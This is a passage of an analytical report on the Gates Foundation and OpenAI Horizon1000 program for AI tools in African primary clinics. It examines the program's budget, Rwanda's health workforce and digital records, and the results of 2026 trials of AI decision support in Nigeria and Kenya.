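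Governments are supposed to decide how to use the tools. OpenAI wrote about supporting African leaders and medical experts with resources, and Gates wrote about backing countries' own work. The partners had therefore not settled on one product at launch, which explains some of the vagueness in their promises. The program could also look quite different from one country to the next.

In Davos, Gates named Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the countries that would follow Rwanda, though he did not name them in his post. He gave no dates, and Barrie (2026), in *Davos26*, reported only that they would join "over time." Gates also did not say how many of the 1,000 clinics each country would have. Kenya could already draw on Penda's experience, at least in Nairobi.

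### The tools

The planned tools fall into roughly four groups:

- **Help with clinical decisions.** OpenAI wrote of making complicated guidelines easier to use. GeekWire added triage, which means sorting patients by urgency, and referrals, and reported that the tools would follow each country's own clinical guidelines.
- **Note-taking.** Software listens to a consultation, writes it down and summarizes it, as some clinics in rich countries already do.
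- **Other paperwork.** This covers registering patients, linking their records from earlier visits and arranging appointments.
- **Advice for patients.** People could ask an AI about their health at home, in their own language and free of charge.

Penda's AI Consult belongs to the first group. The free adviser differs most from what Penda tested, because patients use it without a clinician. Gates's assurance that the tools will "support health workers, not replace them" applies more easily to note-taking than to an adviser that someone consults when no nurse is available, and whose answer may decide whether that person goes to a clinic.

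OpenAI said it included patients because many people already ask AI about their health. A tool built around national guidelines could well be safer than a general chatbot, but the launch texts do not explain who would check its advice.

### One patient, before, during and after a visit

In Davos, Gates described how the tools might work together. A patient would talk to an AI application before coming to the clinic, and the doctor would receive a summary of that conversation. Software would transcribe the consultation, and the patient could ask the application questions afterwards. Reuters' *Bill Gates and OpenAI launch Ksh.6B AI health initiative for Africa* (2026) added that the program would probably focus on pregnant women and people with HIV, especially those who don't share a language with the clinic's staff.

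Suppose a woman who is seven months pregnant has had a headache for two days. At home, she describes it in her own language to a phone app. The app asks about her eyesight and any swelling, then tells her to go to the clinic that day because her answers could point to dangerously high blood pressure.

At the clinic, the nurse already has a summary, translated if necessary, and a record of the woman's earlier visits. The nurse checks the main points and measures her blood pressure while the software drafts the notes. Decision support software, if the clinic also has it, can compare the draft with the national guideline and suggest sending her to a hospital, but the nurse decides. A few days later, at home, the woman asks the application how often to take her tablets, and it answers from her treatment record.

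Nobody has to tell or type the same story twice, but an early mistake can carry through to later steps. If the application mishears the woman and leaves the headache out of its summary, a hurried nurse may not ask about it, and the decision support will comment on notes that also omit it. The clinic also has to be sure that the woman at the desk is the person who used the application. The Penda studies cover only the middle step, where a clinician writes the notes and the model comments on them.

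Gates acknowledged some of this six months later in a speech at a Rwandan medical university, *Paul E. Farmer Butaro Dialogues on Health Equity and Innovation* (Gates, 2026). He listed open questions about AI in health care, including whether software recognized local languages well enough and whether it dealt with the conditions that matter most there. He expected institutions like the university to work out such practicalities.

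### Vertical and horizontal tools

In Davos, Gates distinguished between "vertical" and "horizontal" uses of AI. A vertical tool does one job. His example was AI that helps judge from an ultrasound scan whether a pregnant woman will need a hospital for a complicated birth. Horizon1000 focuses on horizontal tools, which work across all kinds of care. Gates expected 2026 to be the first year in which people would really see them in use.

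At the same session, Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, described an AI tool for a single disease. The Global Fund had spent about $170 million over four years on AI that screens people for tuberculosis, more than three times the Horizon1000 commitment. It used the software in camps for Sudanese refugees in Chad, where there were no radiologists to interpret the results.

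A vertical tool is much easier to test than a horizontal one. Researchers can compare the software's answer on tuberculosis with a laboratory result and count the mistakes. A horizontal tool can go wrong on any complaint that brings a patient to the clinic, and it may be good at coughs and poor at rashes. People may also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as the physicians who rated Penda's visits did. But a tool for one disease gives limited help to a clinic that treats all of them, and a separate tool for each disease would leave staff with a lot of software to learn.

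A commenter in HIFA's *Health Policy Watch*, a thread on a health information forum, proposed a way to address the testing problem. The commenter thought Horizon1000 seemed to offer a "panoply of solutions" and wanted rigorous research on each one separately, beginning with what health workers need to know. That research would show which parts are worth keeping but not whether they work together, and in Gates's example most of the benefit comes from the connections between them.

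### Could a visit take half the time?

The most specific benefit Gates promised was speed. He told the Davos audience that the goal was care of much higher quality and, "if possible, twice as efficient." He went a little further with Reuters, saying that a typical visit could be about twice as fast. He cited no study for either statement in the published reports, and neither launch text includes the claim. Zawya reported the doubling as the program's goal and omitted "if possible."

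Removing paperwork can halve the length of a visit only if paperwork takes up half of it. If it takes a fifth, a clinician who now sees 20 patients a day could see 25, which is useful but far from double. Gates's plan could save more time, because the patient would answer many of the usual questions at home. The nurse would still have to read and check the summary.

At Penda, visits took about a quarter longer with AI Consult. This doesn't refute Gates's estimate, because AI Consult was not a note-taking tool, but it suggests that better care and faster visits may conflict. A clinic that installs decision support along with note-taking software could lose some of the time the note-taking software saves.

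### Why the partners say they are doing it

Gates's main argument is that it would be fairer for AI to arrive everywhere at about the same time, because new medicines and technologies have often reached poor countries decades after rich ones. In his July speech, he said that if things took their normal course, the profit motive would keep AI in rich countries, which he called a great injustice.

He also thinks poor countries could move faster, because their need is greater and their governments are keen. Another reason, according to Sands, is that workers in rich countries may resist AI because they fear for their jobs, while many of those jobs do not exist in poorer countries. This is plausible for radiologists in a refugee camp, but less convincing for clinics that have staff (some of Penda's clinicians did worry about being replaced) and for countries where trained nurses are looking for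 work.

Gates also cited the aid cuts as a motive, but only in spoken remarks. He told Reuters that AI could help the world "get back on track" after the cuts and the rise in child deaths, and Reuters opened its story by saying the program aimed to soften the impact of the cuts. In OpenAI's announcement and Gates's post, the partners promised to bring AI to clinics but did not mention the cuts or promise to make up for lost aid.

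OpenAI said it wanted to close the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. Sam Altman said that AI would be a scientific marvel in any case but would have to improve people's lives to be a "societal marvel." OpenAI also has a commercial interest, which it did not discuss in its announcement. It had released ChatGPT Health earlier that month, and Barrie cited a forecast that AI platforms in health care would earn $57.4 billion worldwide by 2029. Experience in 1,000 clinics would be valuable to any company in that market.

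Reputation may also matter. Gates said in Davos that his foundation would probably rate AI companies on their generosity at some point, as a group it funds already does for drug companies. Such ratings could encourage other companies to give, but the foundation would also be rating OpenAI, its own partner.

### What $50,000 buys a clinic

Divided equally among 1,000 clinics, $50 million would give each one $50,000. The partners did not say they would divide it that way, and some of the money will presumably go to software, language work, evaluation and staff outside the clinics. $50,000 is therefore the most that clinics could receive on average from this commitment.

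Dividing it by year and by patient requires an estimate of how many people a clinic serves. The partners gave no figure, but Penda's 16 clinics offer a rough guide, with about 400,000 visits a year, or 25,000 each. They are busy city clinics that never close, so the last column of the table shows a hypothetical quieter clinic with 5,000 visits a year.

| Money lasts | Per clinic per year | Per visit, 25,000 visits a year | Per visit, 5,000 visits a year |
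|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $25,000 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 3 years | $16,667 | $0.67 | $3.33 |
| 4 years | $12,500 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

These are amounts per visit. The amount per patient would be higher, since many people come more than once a year.

Whether 67 cents a visit is enough depends on what it has to pay for. It would easily cover the language model itself. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that Penda's first version cost about half a US cent per encounter to run. At that rate, 25,000 visits a year would cost $125. Even if voice recognition and repeated checks made each visit 20 times as expensive, the model would cost $2,500 per clinic per year, or 15% of the budget over three years.

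Most of the expense probably lies elsewhere. That half a cent excludes engineering, equipment and support, and Penda also relied on coaching to get clinicians to act on the alerts. A clinic that keeps its notes on paper would first need computers and a record system. Sands warned in Davos that many clinics lack an internet connection or even electricity. The missing split between cash and technology is important because the model access that OpenAI is best placed to donate is probably the cheapest of these needs.

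The money would be spread thinly if everyone in the "surrounding communities" also got a health adviser. If each clinic served 10,000 people, a number used here only for illustration, the program would cover 10 million people, and $50 million would come to $5 per person, or $1.67 a year over three years. WHO estimated that closing Africa's staffing gap would cost roughly $4 per person per year.

### What the announcement left open

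The largest gap in the announcement is that it doesn't define "reach." Reporters chose their own wording. Lichtenberg wrote that the partners aimed to "equip" 1,000 clinics with AI tools, and Jerving wrote that they would "work in" them. A clinic could count as reached when someone installs the software, when the staff finish their training, or when they use the software with most patients. Regular use can come long after installation. Months after Penda introduced AI Consult, its clinicians still used the tool in fewer than half of visits.

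Several other terms also lack a definition:

- The partners did not say who belongs to a clinic's surrounding community, or whether one conversation with an application is enough to count a person as reached.
- They set no conditions for choosing clinics. It would be much quicker to find 1,000 that already have electronic records than 1,000 that need help most.
- They did not name the OpenAI models that clinics would use, or say whether a government could choose another company's model.
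- They did not say who would pay once the $50 million runs out. Adegoke noted that earlier technology projects in developing countries had struggled at that point, and that AI needs continuing maintenance.

Later publications did little to fill these gaps. In July 2026, when Gates visited Rwanda, a New Times article carried by allAfrica repeated the original terms. The Gates Foundation's page on its AI work, *AI for Equity*, links to Gates's launch post but gives no budget or progress figures for the program.

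OpenAI wrote that the partners would judge success by "what meaningfully improves care" for patients and health workers, and that they looked forward to "learning openly." That is a better standard than a count of clinics, but OpenAI specified no measure, baseline or independent evaluator, and did not commit the partners to publishing results. Whether the program is judged a success could depend on the measure chosen, as it would have at Penda, where the records improved but visits grew longer.

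## Rwanda: starting conditions and the rollout through 2026

Rwanda is the first country where the partners have to turn general promises into tools that clinic staff use. After a visit in July 2026, Gates wrote that pilots were running there. He did not say how many, and no count of participating clinics had come to light by early December. Information about what Rwanda had in place before the program is much better.

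### Why Rwanda came first

In his launch post, Gates pointed to Rwanda's shortage of health workers and its government's early interest in AI. The shortage alone can't explain the choice, because more than 20 African countries have fewer health workers per person, according to a chart in *4X4 Reform* (2024), by Rwanda's Ministry of Health. Rwanda's advantage was that it already had a large network of community health workers, good internet coverage, and a national center that collects health data.

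Paula Ingabire, the minister for information technology and innovation, told the Davos audience that Rwanda had more than 60,000 community health workers. A New times article on allAfrica in July 2026 gave the number as 58,000. By either count, they outnumber the country's registered health professionals about two to one.

The workforce of 58,000 is probably organized into teams of four at village level, with each worker serving about 60 households. The same article instead describes teams of four in each cell, a local unit made up of several villages, with about 60 households per team. But 58,000 workers make 14,500 teams, which is close to Rwanda's total of about 14,800 villages and far more than its roughly 2,100 cells. At 60 households per team, they would reach only 870,000 households, roughly a quarter of the country's total, while 60 per worker gives about 3.5 million, which is close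 to the actual number.

In *Memories from an inspiring trip to Rwanda*, Gates described the rounds of one of these workers, Gaudence Ngendahayo, in Mwulire, a rural area in the east. She goes from house to house, treats simple illnesses and sends other patients to the Mwulire Health Center, a new facility that serves more than 37,000 people. Nurses do most of the work there, including births, vaccinations and HIV care, and refer complicated cases to a district hospital.

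Internet access reaches around 97% of the population, according to Ingabire. Coverage figures usually mean that a signal is available where people live, which doesn't guarantee a working connection in every clinic. The New Times' *Inside health initiatives that shaped 2025* mentions rural health centers that still had trouble with connectivity and training. But Peter Sands of the Global Fund, who had warned in Davos about clinics without internet or power, praised Rwanda's connectivity and called the country "a beacon of what can be done," as Jerving reported.

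### Digital records and the national data center

Many Rwandan clinics already keep the digital notes that decision support needs. The main record system for health centers, e-Ubuzima, runs in about 70% of roughly 500 centers, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools*. Those 350 or so centers far outnumber the roughly 50 clinics in the planned first test. Some facilities use another system, E-Fiche, which has the same name as the Kigali company that has a Gates Foundation grant.

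Community health workers are also moving from paper registers to a digital record. The New Times reported that the registers had captured only about 5% of the relevant patient data.

These systems send data to the National Health Intelligence Center in Kigali. Health Minister Sabin Nsanzimana opened it in April 2025, according to the Rwandan Ministry of Health's *New Health Intelligence Center to drive real-time, evidence-based decisions* (2025). The center combines patient records with data on births, deaths and medicine stocks. According to the ministry's page *National Health Intelligence Center (NHIC)*, software converts the data to common formats, checks it and displays the results on dashboards for officials.

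Suppose a community health worker treats a child for malaria and enters the test result and medicine in the digital record. The child gets worse, and a nurse at the health center records a second visit in e-Ubuzima. Officials in Kigali can count both visits and send more medicine to a district with many similar entries. But Resolve to Save Lives described a link between e-Ubuzima and the community workers' tools as a plan, so the nurse may not see the record of the first visit. An AI tool checking the nurse's notes could also lack that history, even if the national statistics are good.

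The center also has an AI lab, which works on predictions and tools for medical decisions. The ministry credits the center with shorter waiting times and faster ambulance dispatch, according to a July report on allAfrica. The report contains no measurements, and any such gains would come from better data and planning, so they are not evidence about language models in clinics.

The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a separate project, dates from the same month. In April 2025, at an AI summit in Kigali, Ingabire signed the hub agreement, worth up to $7.5 million, with Trevor Mundel, the Gates Foundation's president of global health. Ingabire told the Davos audience that many countries had run AI pilots and asked how to get beyond them. The hub's approach is to choose "a handful of use cases" and expand those. It is not limited to health care, though one of the founders Gates met there runs Ambucycle,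 which works on emergency medical transport.

These conditions make Rwanda a sensible place to start, but success there would be weak evidence that the program would work in clinics in countries with patchy records or no reliable internet.

### One health worker per 1,000 people, or almost four?

Gates wrote in January that Rwanda had one health worker per 1,000 people, while WHO recommends about four, and that closing the gap would take 180 years at the current pace. On the same day in Davos, Ingabire described Rwanda's plan to quadruple its health workforce in four years. Cullinan paraphrased her as saying that Rwanda had "already almost achieved" this. Taken at face value, the two claims can't both be accurate for January 2026.

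Both relate to the 4x4 reform, a training program that the cabinet approved in July 2023. The 180-year figure comes from the health ministry, whose web page *4X4 Reform* says it would take that long "without any changes," a condition Gates left out. The figure therefore describes the path Rwanda was on before the reform, although the reform was two and a half years old when Gates wrote of the "current pace." *Rwanda Aims for Four Doctors Per Thousand Patients* (Tabaro, 2024) reports that Nsanzimana used a similar figure, 187 years, when he presented the reform in January 2024.

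Even for the earlier period, 180 years implies very slow progress. Going from 1 health worker per 1,000 people to WHO's full benchmark of 4.45 in that time means a net gain of about two workers per 100,000 people each year. Before the reform, Rwanda enrolled 1,604 health students a year, or about 12 per 100,000 people. The estimate makes sense only if dropouts, departures and population growth offset most of each year's intake. That is possible, but the ministry gave no calculation with the estimate.

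#### How many health workers Rwanda has

Rwanda's starting ratio of health workers to population depends on which workers it includes. In December 2023 the ministry had close to 28,000 registered health workers in a country of roughly 13.5 million people, or about two per 1,000, which is double the ratio Gates used. In *The 4×4 strategy*, an interview published by the French aid program L'Initiative, Menelas Nkeshimana, who runs the reform at the ministry, used a narrower definition that covers only doctors, nurses, midwives and pharmacists. The register lists 20,252 of those, or 1.5 per 1,000.

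Umunota's *Rwanda quadruples medical workforce in four years through “4×4” program* (2026) gives a lower starting point of 16,000 workers, about 1.2 per 1,000 people. Umunota is a minor outlet, but its figure is the closest to the official ratio. The figure may exclude people who are registered but do not work in the health system.

WHO's benchmark covers only doctors, nurses and midwives. The table applies that definition and the broadest one to the ministry's figures. The 2028 columns assume the reform meets every graduation target, all graduates find work in Rwanda and nobody leaves. They use a population of 14.6 million and exclude newly qualified specialists because they were already doctors.

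| Who counts | Workers, December 2023 | Per 1,000 people | Workers, 2028 | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, nurses and midwives | 18,950 | 1.4 | 41,600 | 2.9 |
| All registered health workers | 28,000 | 2.1 | 60,000 | 4.1 |

Rwanda can reach four health workers per 1,000 people by 2028 only if it counts pharmacists, laboratory staff and others whom WHO's benchmark excludes. Even then, the workforce would only roughly double from the registered total. The claim of quadrupling is closer to Umunota's figures, since its target of 58,582 workers is 3.7 times its baseline of 16,000.

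The government's wider health plan is less ambitious. *Health Sector Strategic Plan V 2024–2029* (2025) sets targets of 32 doctors and 171 nurses per 100,000 people, or about two per 1,000 combined. It also sets a target of 185 midwives per 100,000 people. That would require about 27,000 midwives, but the 4x4 reform would bring the total to only about 7,300. The target was probably meant to be per 100,000 women of childbearing age. If so, the plan would give Rwanda about 2.5 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people.

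#### What has almost quadrupled

The yearly intake of students has nearly quadrupled. State Minister Yvan Butera told a parliamentary committee in March 2025 that it had risen from 1,604 to nearly 6,000, according to The New Times' *Enrollment of medical students more than triples*. Umunota later reported 6,400 graduates for 2025, but its starting figure of 1,600 matches the ministry's count of new students, so the 6,400 are probably new students too.

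The ministry describes the reform both as quadrupling the "production" of health workers and as quadrupling their number, so the two are easily confused. Production can jump as soon as schools admit more students, but the workforce grows only when those students graduate and find jobs. Most students who enrolled in 2024 and 2025 could not have qualified by January 2026.

Enrollment has also fallen well short of the plan. This table compares the ministry's 2024 targets with the results in Nkurunziza, *Rwanda’s 4×4 Reform*, both as yearly averages for 2023 to 2025.

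| New students per year | Before the reform | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 648 | 3,651 | 2,374 |
| Midwives | 72 | 1,406 | 1,050 |
| Allied health workers | 495 | 2,146 | 1,058 |
| General doctors | 203 | 492 | 362 |
| Pharmacists | 77 | 273 | 228 |
| Dental surgeons | 37 | 60 | 52 |

Nkurunziza gives a lower starting figure of 229 for allied health workers, who include laboratory and X-ray staff. In a February 2026 press release, *4×4 Health Workforce Reform records significant midterm progress*, the ministry reported that more than 16,360 students had enrolled by December 2025. Its targets for those three years add up to 24,668, so Rwanda reached about two-thirds of the total. The increase from 72 new midwifery students a year to 1,050 is still large.

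The two January claims are consistent only if each means something narrower than its wording suggests. Gates described the path Rwanda was on before 2023, and the claim from Davos fits student intake. Neither shows how many health workers Rwanda had when Horizon1000 began. The February press release covers students and training programs but gives no count of working staff.

The ministry estimated that the reform would cost $395 million over four years, nearly eight times the $50 million Horizon1000 commitment for all countries. At $7,937 per student, $50 million would train about 6,300 people. The budget covers teaching, student support, buildings and equipment, but not the graduates' salaries. Without money for salaries, graduates could end up unemployed, as some trained health workers elsewhere in Africa are.

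Ingabire argued that a larger workforce would need the tools to provide better care, and did not present AI as a substitute for this hiring. Decision support may well suit newly qualified nurses more than experienced ones, although the Penda studies did not show that.

### What Rwanda wants from AI

The first use Ingabire listed was a tool to help community health workers diagnose malaria and predict where and when cases would appear. Malaria makes up about 70% of the cases these workers handle each year. Gates said after his visit that they treat around 60% of all malaria cases in Rwanda.

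A language model may add little to a straightforward malaria case, because a quick blood test usually shows whether a fever is malaria and the treatment is standard. It could be more useful when the test is negative and the health worker has to decide what else might be wrong, or whether a child needs to see a nurse that day.

The health ministry had already introduced digital decision-support tools for community health workers in May 2025. According to The New Times, those tools guide screening and referral and help workers spot dangerous pregnancies and sick children earlier. Horizon1000's tools would have to improve on them, or at least work alongside them, to justify the cost and the extra training.

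Rwanda already uses AI to predict malaria outbreaks, a separate task that depends mainly on case records, weather and location. It also uses drones to find and spray mosquito breeding sites. This work is closer to the single-disease tools that Gates called "vertical" than to the general-purpose tools he wanted Horizon1000 to provide.

Rwanda also wants software to take over some administrative work. Andrew Muhire, a senior health ministry official, told the Associated Press, according to a report published by Africanews, that the program would reduce the administrative burden and help staff make quicker and more accurate decisions. Community health workers had a lot of record-keeping to do, since they used to fill in several paper registers. But the digital record is supposed to reduce that work even without AI, so a fair test of AI would compare the digital record with and without it.

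The government's third aim is to stop clinics from running out of medicine. The basic calculation is simple:

amount to order = expected use until the next delivery + safety reserve − stock in hand

Suppose a health center uses 200 courses of malaria treatment a month, keeps a reserve of 50 and has 150 left. It would normally order 100. If a forecast based on rainfall and recent cases puts next month's use at 350, it should order 250. If it ordered the usual 100, it would start the month with 250 courses and run out after about three weeks, so even a rough forecast is useful if the supplier can deliver in time.

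Ordinary statistical software can make such forecasts, and the stock data already reaches the Health Intelligence Center. Ingabire said that Rwanda had a lot of unused data and that models needed training on the country's own data. That work is different from giving a nurse access to one of OpenAI's general models.

### What was running by the end of 2026

The Associated Press reported in January that Rwanda would test the technology in more than 50 clinics. The report did not name the clinics or tools, or give a start date. Fifty clinics would be about a tenth of Rwanda's health centers and 5% of the program's goal of 1,000. Even if every health center in Rwanda joined, the partners would be about halfway to that goal, unless they also counted smaller facilities.

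The best evidence that the program is being delivered comes from Gates's visit. On July 20 he met community health workers in Mwulire and heard about the rollout of their digital records. The next day he toured the Health Intelligence Center, which houses Horizon1000. He later wrote that a highlight of the week was finding "real pilots underway" and not just plans.

That is a firsthand account, but it comes from the program's main backer and has few details. Gates did not name a tool or clinic, give a number of users, or mention staff training or regulatory approval. In January he had looked forward to seeing health workers use AI on his next trip to Africa, but his description of the Mwulire clinic does not mention any doing so. He also wrote that he couldn't wait for the day when "we can point to a patient" who had received better care because of the program, which implies that the day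 had not yet come.

Gates was more cautious in his speech on July 22. He said that Rwanda's digital systems would be the foundation for a next generation powered by AI, and that the country was working with AI companies to see how the technology could help. A day later, a New Times overview on allAfrica still described the deployment as something the program "plans" to do. These accounts could all be true if a few small pilots had begun but the wider rollout had not.

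The table separates systems in use from plans, as of the latest available reports.

| Project | Status |
|---|---|
| National Health Intelligence Center | Open since April 2025 |
| e-Ubuzima records | In use in about 70% of health centers |
| Digital records for community health workers | Rollout in progress in July 2026 |
| Earlier decision support for community health workers | Introduced in May 2025, before Horizon1000 |
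| Horizon1000 pilots in Rwanda | Running in July 2026, number and locations unknown |
| Test in more than 50 clinics | Announced in January 2026, size unconfirmed |
| Outbreak prediction at the center | Planned expansion with the Gates Foundation |
| Horizon1000 in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria | Planned, with no dates |

Most of the work clearly under way in Rwanda began before Horizon1000 or does not depend on it. If care improves over the next two years, the new staff and digital records could be responsible. To isolate the effect of the AI tools, the partners would need to compare clinics that have them with similar clinics that don't.

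The closest thing to a start in Kenya is the Gates Foundation's August 2026 grant to AMREF Health Africa, but that may be a parallel project. The main evidence of a plan for South Africa and Nigeria is still Gates's remark in Davos that they would follow Rwanda.

### Anthropic and other suppliers

Rwanda's health system remains open to AI companies other than OpenAI. At the January 2026 Davos session where Gates promoted Horizon1000, Ingabire said that her government was also talking to Anthropic, the OpenAI competitor that makes the Claude models, about a "health intelligence platform". The platform would feed into national planning and help the government decide where to send resources. The Health Intelligence Center, where Horizon1000 is based, does the same kind of planning. The outcome of the talks is not clear from her remarks.

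Other suppliers are working directly with clinicians. Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting* describes a pilot that gives clinicians free access to OpenEvidence, a tool that answers medical questions from published research and cites its sources. The clinicians rate the answers and report where the tool falls short. The citations make its answers easier to check than an unsupported answer from a general chatbot, but research from richer countries may not fit a clinic with few tests and medicines.

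The global health nonprofit PATH has compared several companies' models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a "silent" trial in Rwanda, in which researchers collect the models' answers without letting them influence care. The trial includes questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language. PATH did not present it as part of Horizon1000, but the results could help Rwanda choose a model based on performance instead of accepting whichever one a donor supplies.

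## January to June 2026: do patients get better when clinicians have AI help?

Two studies from the first half of 2026 looked at whether a language model's advice improves the care of real patients, and neither found clear evidence that it does. In Nigeria, AI feedback led health workers to rewrite many of their care plans, but physicians who examined the same patients saw little improvement. In Kenya, patients whose clinicians had AI Consult fared about as well as other patients, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

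Neither study tested Horizon1000, since both had finished enrolling patients by July 2025, six months before the launch. They are still the most relevant evidence for the program because they tested decision support, one of its planned tools, in African clinics with staff who are not doctors. The Gates Foundation paid for the Kenyan trial and shared the cost of the Nigerian study with the World Bank.

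### A second opinion in Kano

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria. The 21 health workers who took part were community health extension workers, who train for three years and often provide most of the care in rural public clinics. Each visit followed the same steps:

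1. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and medicines.
2. The record system sent the plan to a language model, which replied with comments.
3. The health worker wrote a second version of the plan and was free to ignore the comments.
4. A physician at the clinic examined the patient from scratch and provided the actual treatment.
5. Research staff offered extra laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with matching symptoms.
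6. The physician, now with all the test results, rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which one came after the AI's comments.

No patient received treatment on the AI's advice, so the study measured the quality of plans and not whether anyone recovered. It compared two plans by the same health worker for the same patient, so differences between patients or between staff can't distort the result.

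The health workers liked the tool. After 95% of visits they reported that it had helped them provide better care. They changed the tests they wanted in 33% of plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the medicines in 54%. They reported an AI error after only 0.5% of visits, but more than half said in a final survey that the tool had made errors. Reporting an error during a visit meant writing an explanation, which may have discouraged reporting.

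### What the physicians saw

The on-site physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the revised plans that share was about one percentage point lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. (These ratings cover 450 patients, because a software fault in the first weeks always showed physicians the original plan first.)

With AI feedback, the share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell from about 38% to 36%, and the share that lacked needed care instructions from 41% to 39%. But tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The physicians judged the two plans equally harmful in about half of cases and otherwise preferred the AI-assisted plan only slightly more often than the original. There was weak evidence that the feedback removed some of the most dangerous plans, about one in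 every 100.

Academic physicians who read only the written records were much more positive about the AI's help. Abaluck and colleagues had them review 59 patients, mostly cases where the on-site physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between it and the plan made with AI help. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 47% of the plans made with AI help. The on-site physicians had found no clear improvement in the plans for the same 59 patients.

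Most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI often advised health workers to address it, even though it had been instructed to give high blood pressure low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. The academics, who had more training, may have been right to value this advice for the patient's long-term health. Or the on-site physicians may have known from talking to the patients that the advice would not solve the problem the patients came with, or that the patients were unlikely to follow it. The study can't determine who was right, but it shows that whether a tool looks useful can depend on who reviews it.

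### Why laboratory tests are a stricter check

As in the Penda error study, an expert may rate a plan more highly just because the notes are fuller. An expert who sees only the record also can't tell what the health worker failed to ask or write down. A blood test avoids both problems because its result doesn't depend on the notes.

The test results also showed that the tests the physicians ordered caught only 4 of the 49 cases of anemia, so a health worker who copied a physician's plan exactly would still have missed most of them.

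This table shows how many tests the health workers planned and how many of the patients with an abnormal result those tests would have identified.

| Condition | Patients with an abnormal result | Tests before AI | Tests after AI | Cases caught before AI | Cases caught after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 364 | 334 | 13 | 12 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 31 | 46 | 2 | 3 |
| Anemia | 49 | 48 | 75 | 4 | 5 |
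| Total | 79 | 443 | 455 | 19 | 20 |

After the AI's comments, the plans included 12 more tests overall and caught one more case. Ordering fewer malaria tests made sense because the study took place in the dry season and under 3% of patients had malaria. The one malaria case that dropped out did so because of a misunderstanding. The AI had advised making sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the medicine.

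The anemia results are the least encouraging. Only one of the 27 tests added because of the AI was positive (3.7%), compared with 11% when everyone with suspicious symptoms was offered a test. If the AI could recognize likely anemia, its rate should have been the higher one. For urinary infections, one of the 15 added tests was positive, slightly better than the wider group's 4%, but one positive test is too few to show much. The tests cost about 50 cents each, so a few extra negative results might still be worth paying for.

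Treatment hardly changed either. For the three conditions together, the original plans gave the wrong treatment, or none where it was needed, in 7.4% of cases. The AI's comments lowered this by 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Laboratory tests are a strict check, but these covered only three conditions, so they can't show whether the AI gave good advice about a rash or a painful joint. The sample also had only 15 cases each of malaria and urinary infection, too few to detect anything but a large improvement.

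### Good advice mixed with bad

The AI suggested 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to judge whether each change would bring the plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have moved it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear.

Health workers followed about a third of the software's suggestions. Of the changes they made, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, only slightly better than if they had chosen suggestions at random. This matters for programs like Horizon1000, which leave decisions to health workers and rely on them to catch the software's mistakes.

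Poor information was part of the problem. When the researchers regenerated the comments using the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, the AI's advice on tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

The health workers also knew that a physician would take over, so they may have worked differently than they would alone. They would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, which means many cases were harder than the ones they usually manage themselves.

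### The Kenyan trial

The trial in Penda Health's clinics measured patient outcomes. PATH (2025) launched it to find out whether AI could reduce missed diagnoses and repeat visits. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April 22 and July 16, 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in June 2026.

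In this cluster-randomized trial, a statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Each patient's group depended on which clinician led the visit. Randomizing individual patients would have been less reliable, because clinicians could have used what they learned from the AI's alerts to treat patients in the group without it. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. To allow for this, the researchers planned for 50% more patients than a trial that randomized individual patients would need.

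The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned trip to a hospital or emergency service, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an unsuitable prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and pairs of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported problem. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians had used AI.

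Follow-up was far better than in the 2025 error study, where only about 39% of patients answered the phone. Agweyu and colleagues lost touch with only 90 patients. About twice as many were in the AI group (61 versus 29), but this would matter only if the missing patients had done much worse than everyone else.

OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda developed the tool, and two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation had no role in designing the trial or analyzing its data. The main finding was disappointing for all of them, so there is little reason to suspect bias in the tool's favor.

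### More failures, but a lower adjusted ratio

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). By this simple count, patients did slightly worse with AI, but the difference is about 1.5 failures per 1,000 patients and could easily be due to chance.

The main analysis gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, meaning that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Michigan Public reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which may confuse readers who look at the raw counts.

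The two results can point in opposite directions because the adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. Suppose there are only two clinics. Clinic A has sicker patients, and most of its clinicians happen to be in the AI group.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
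| Both clinics | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

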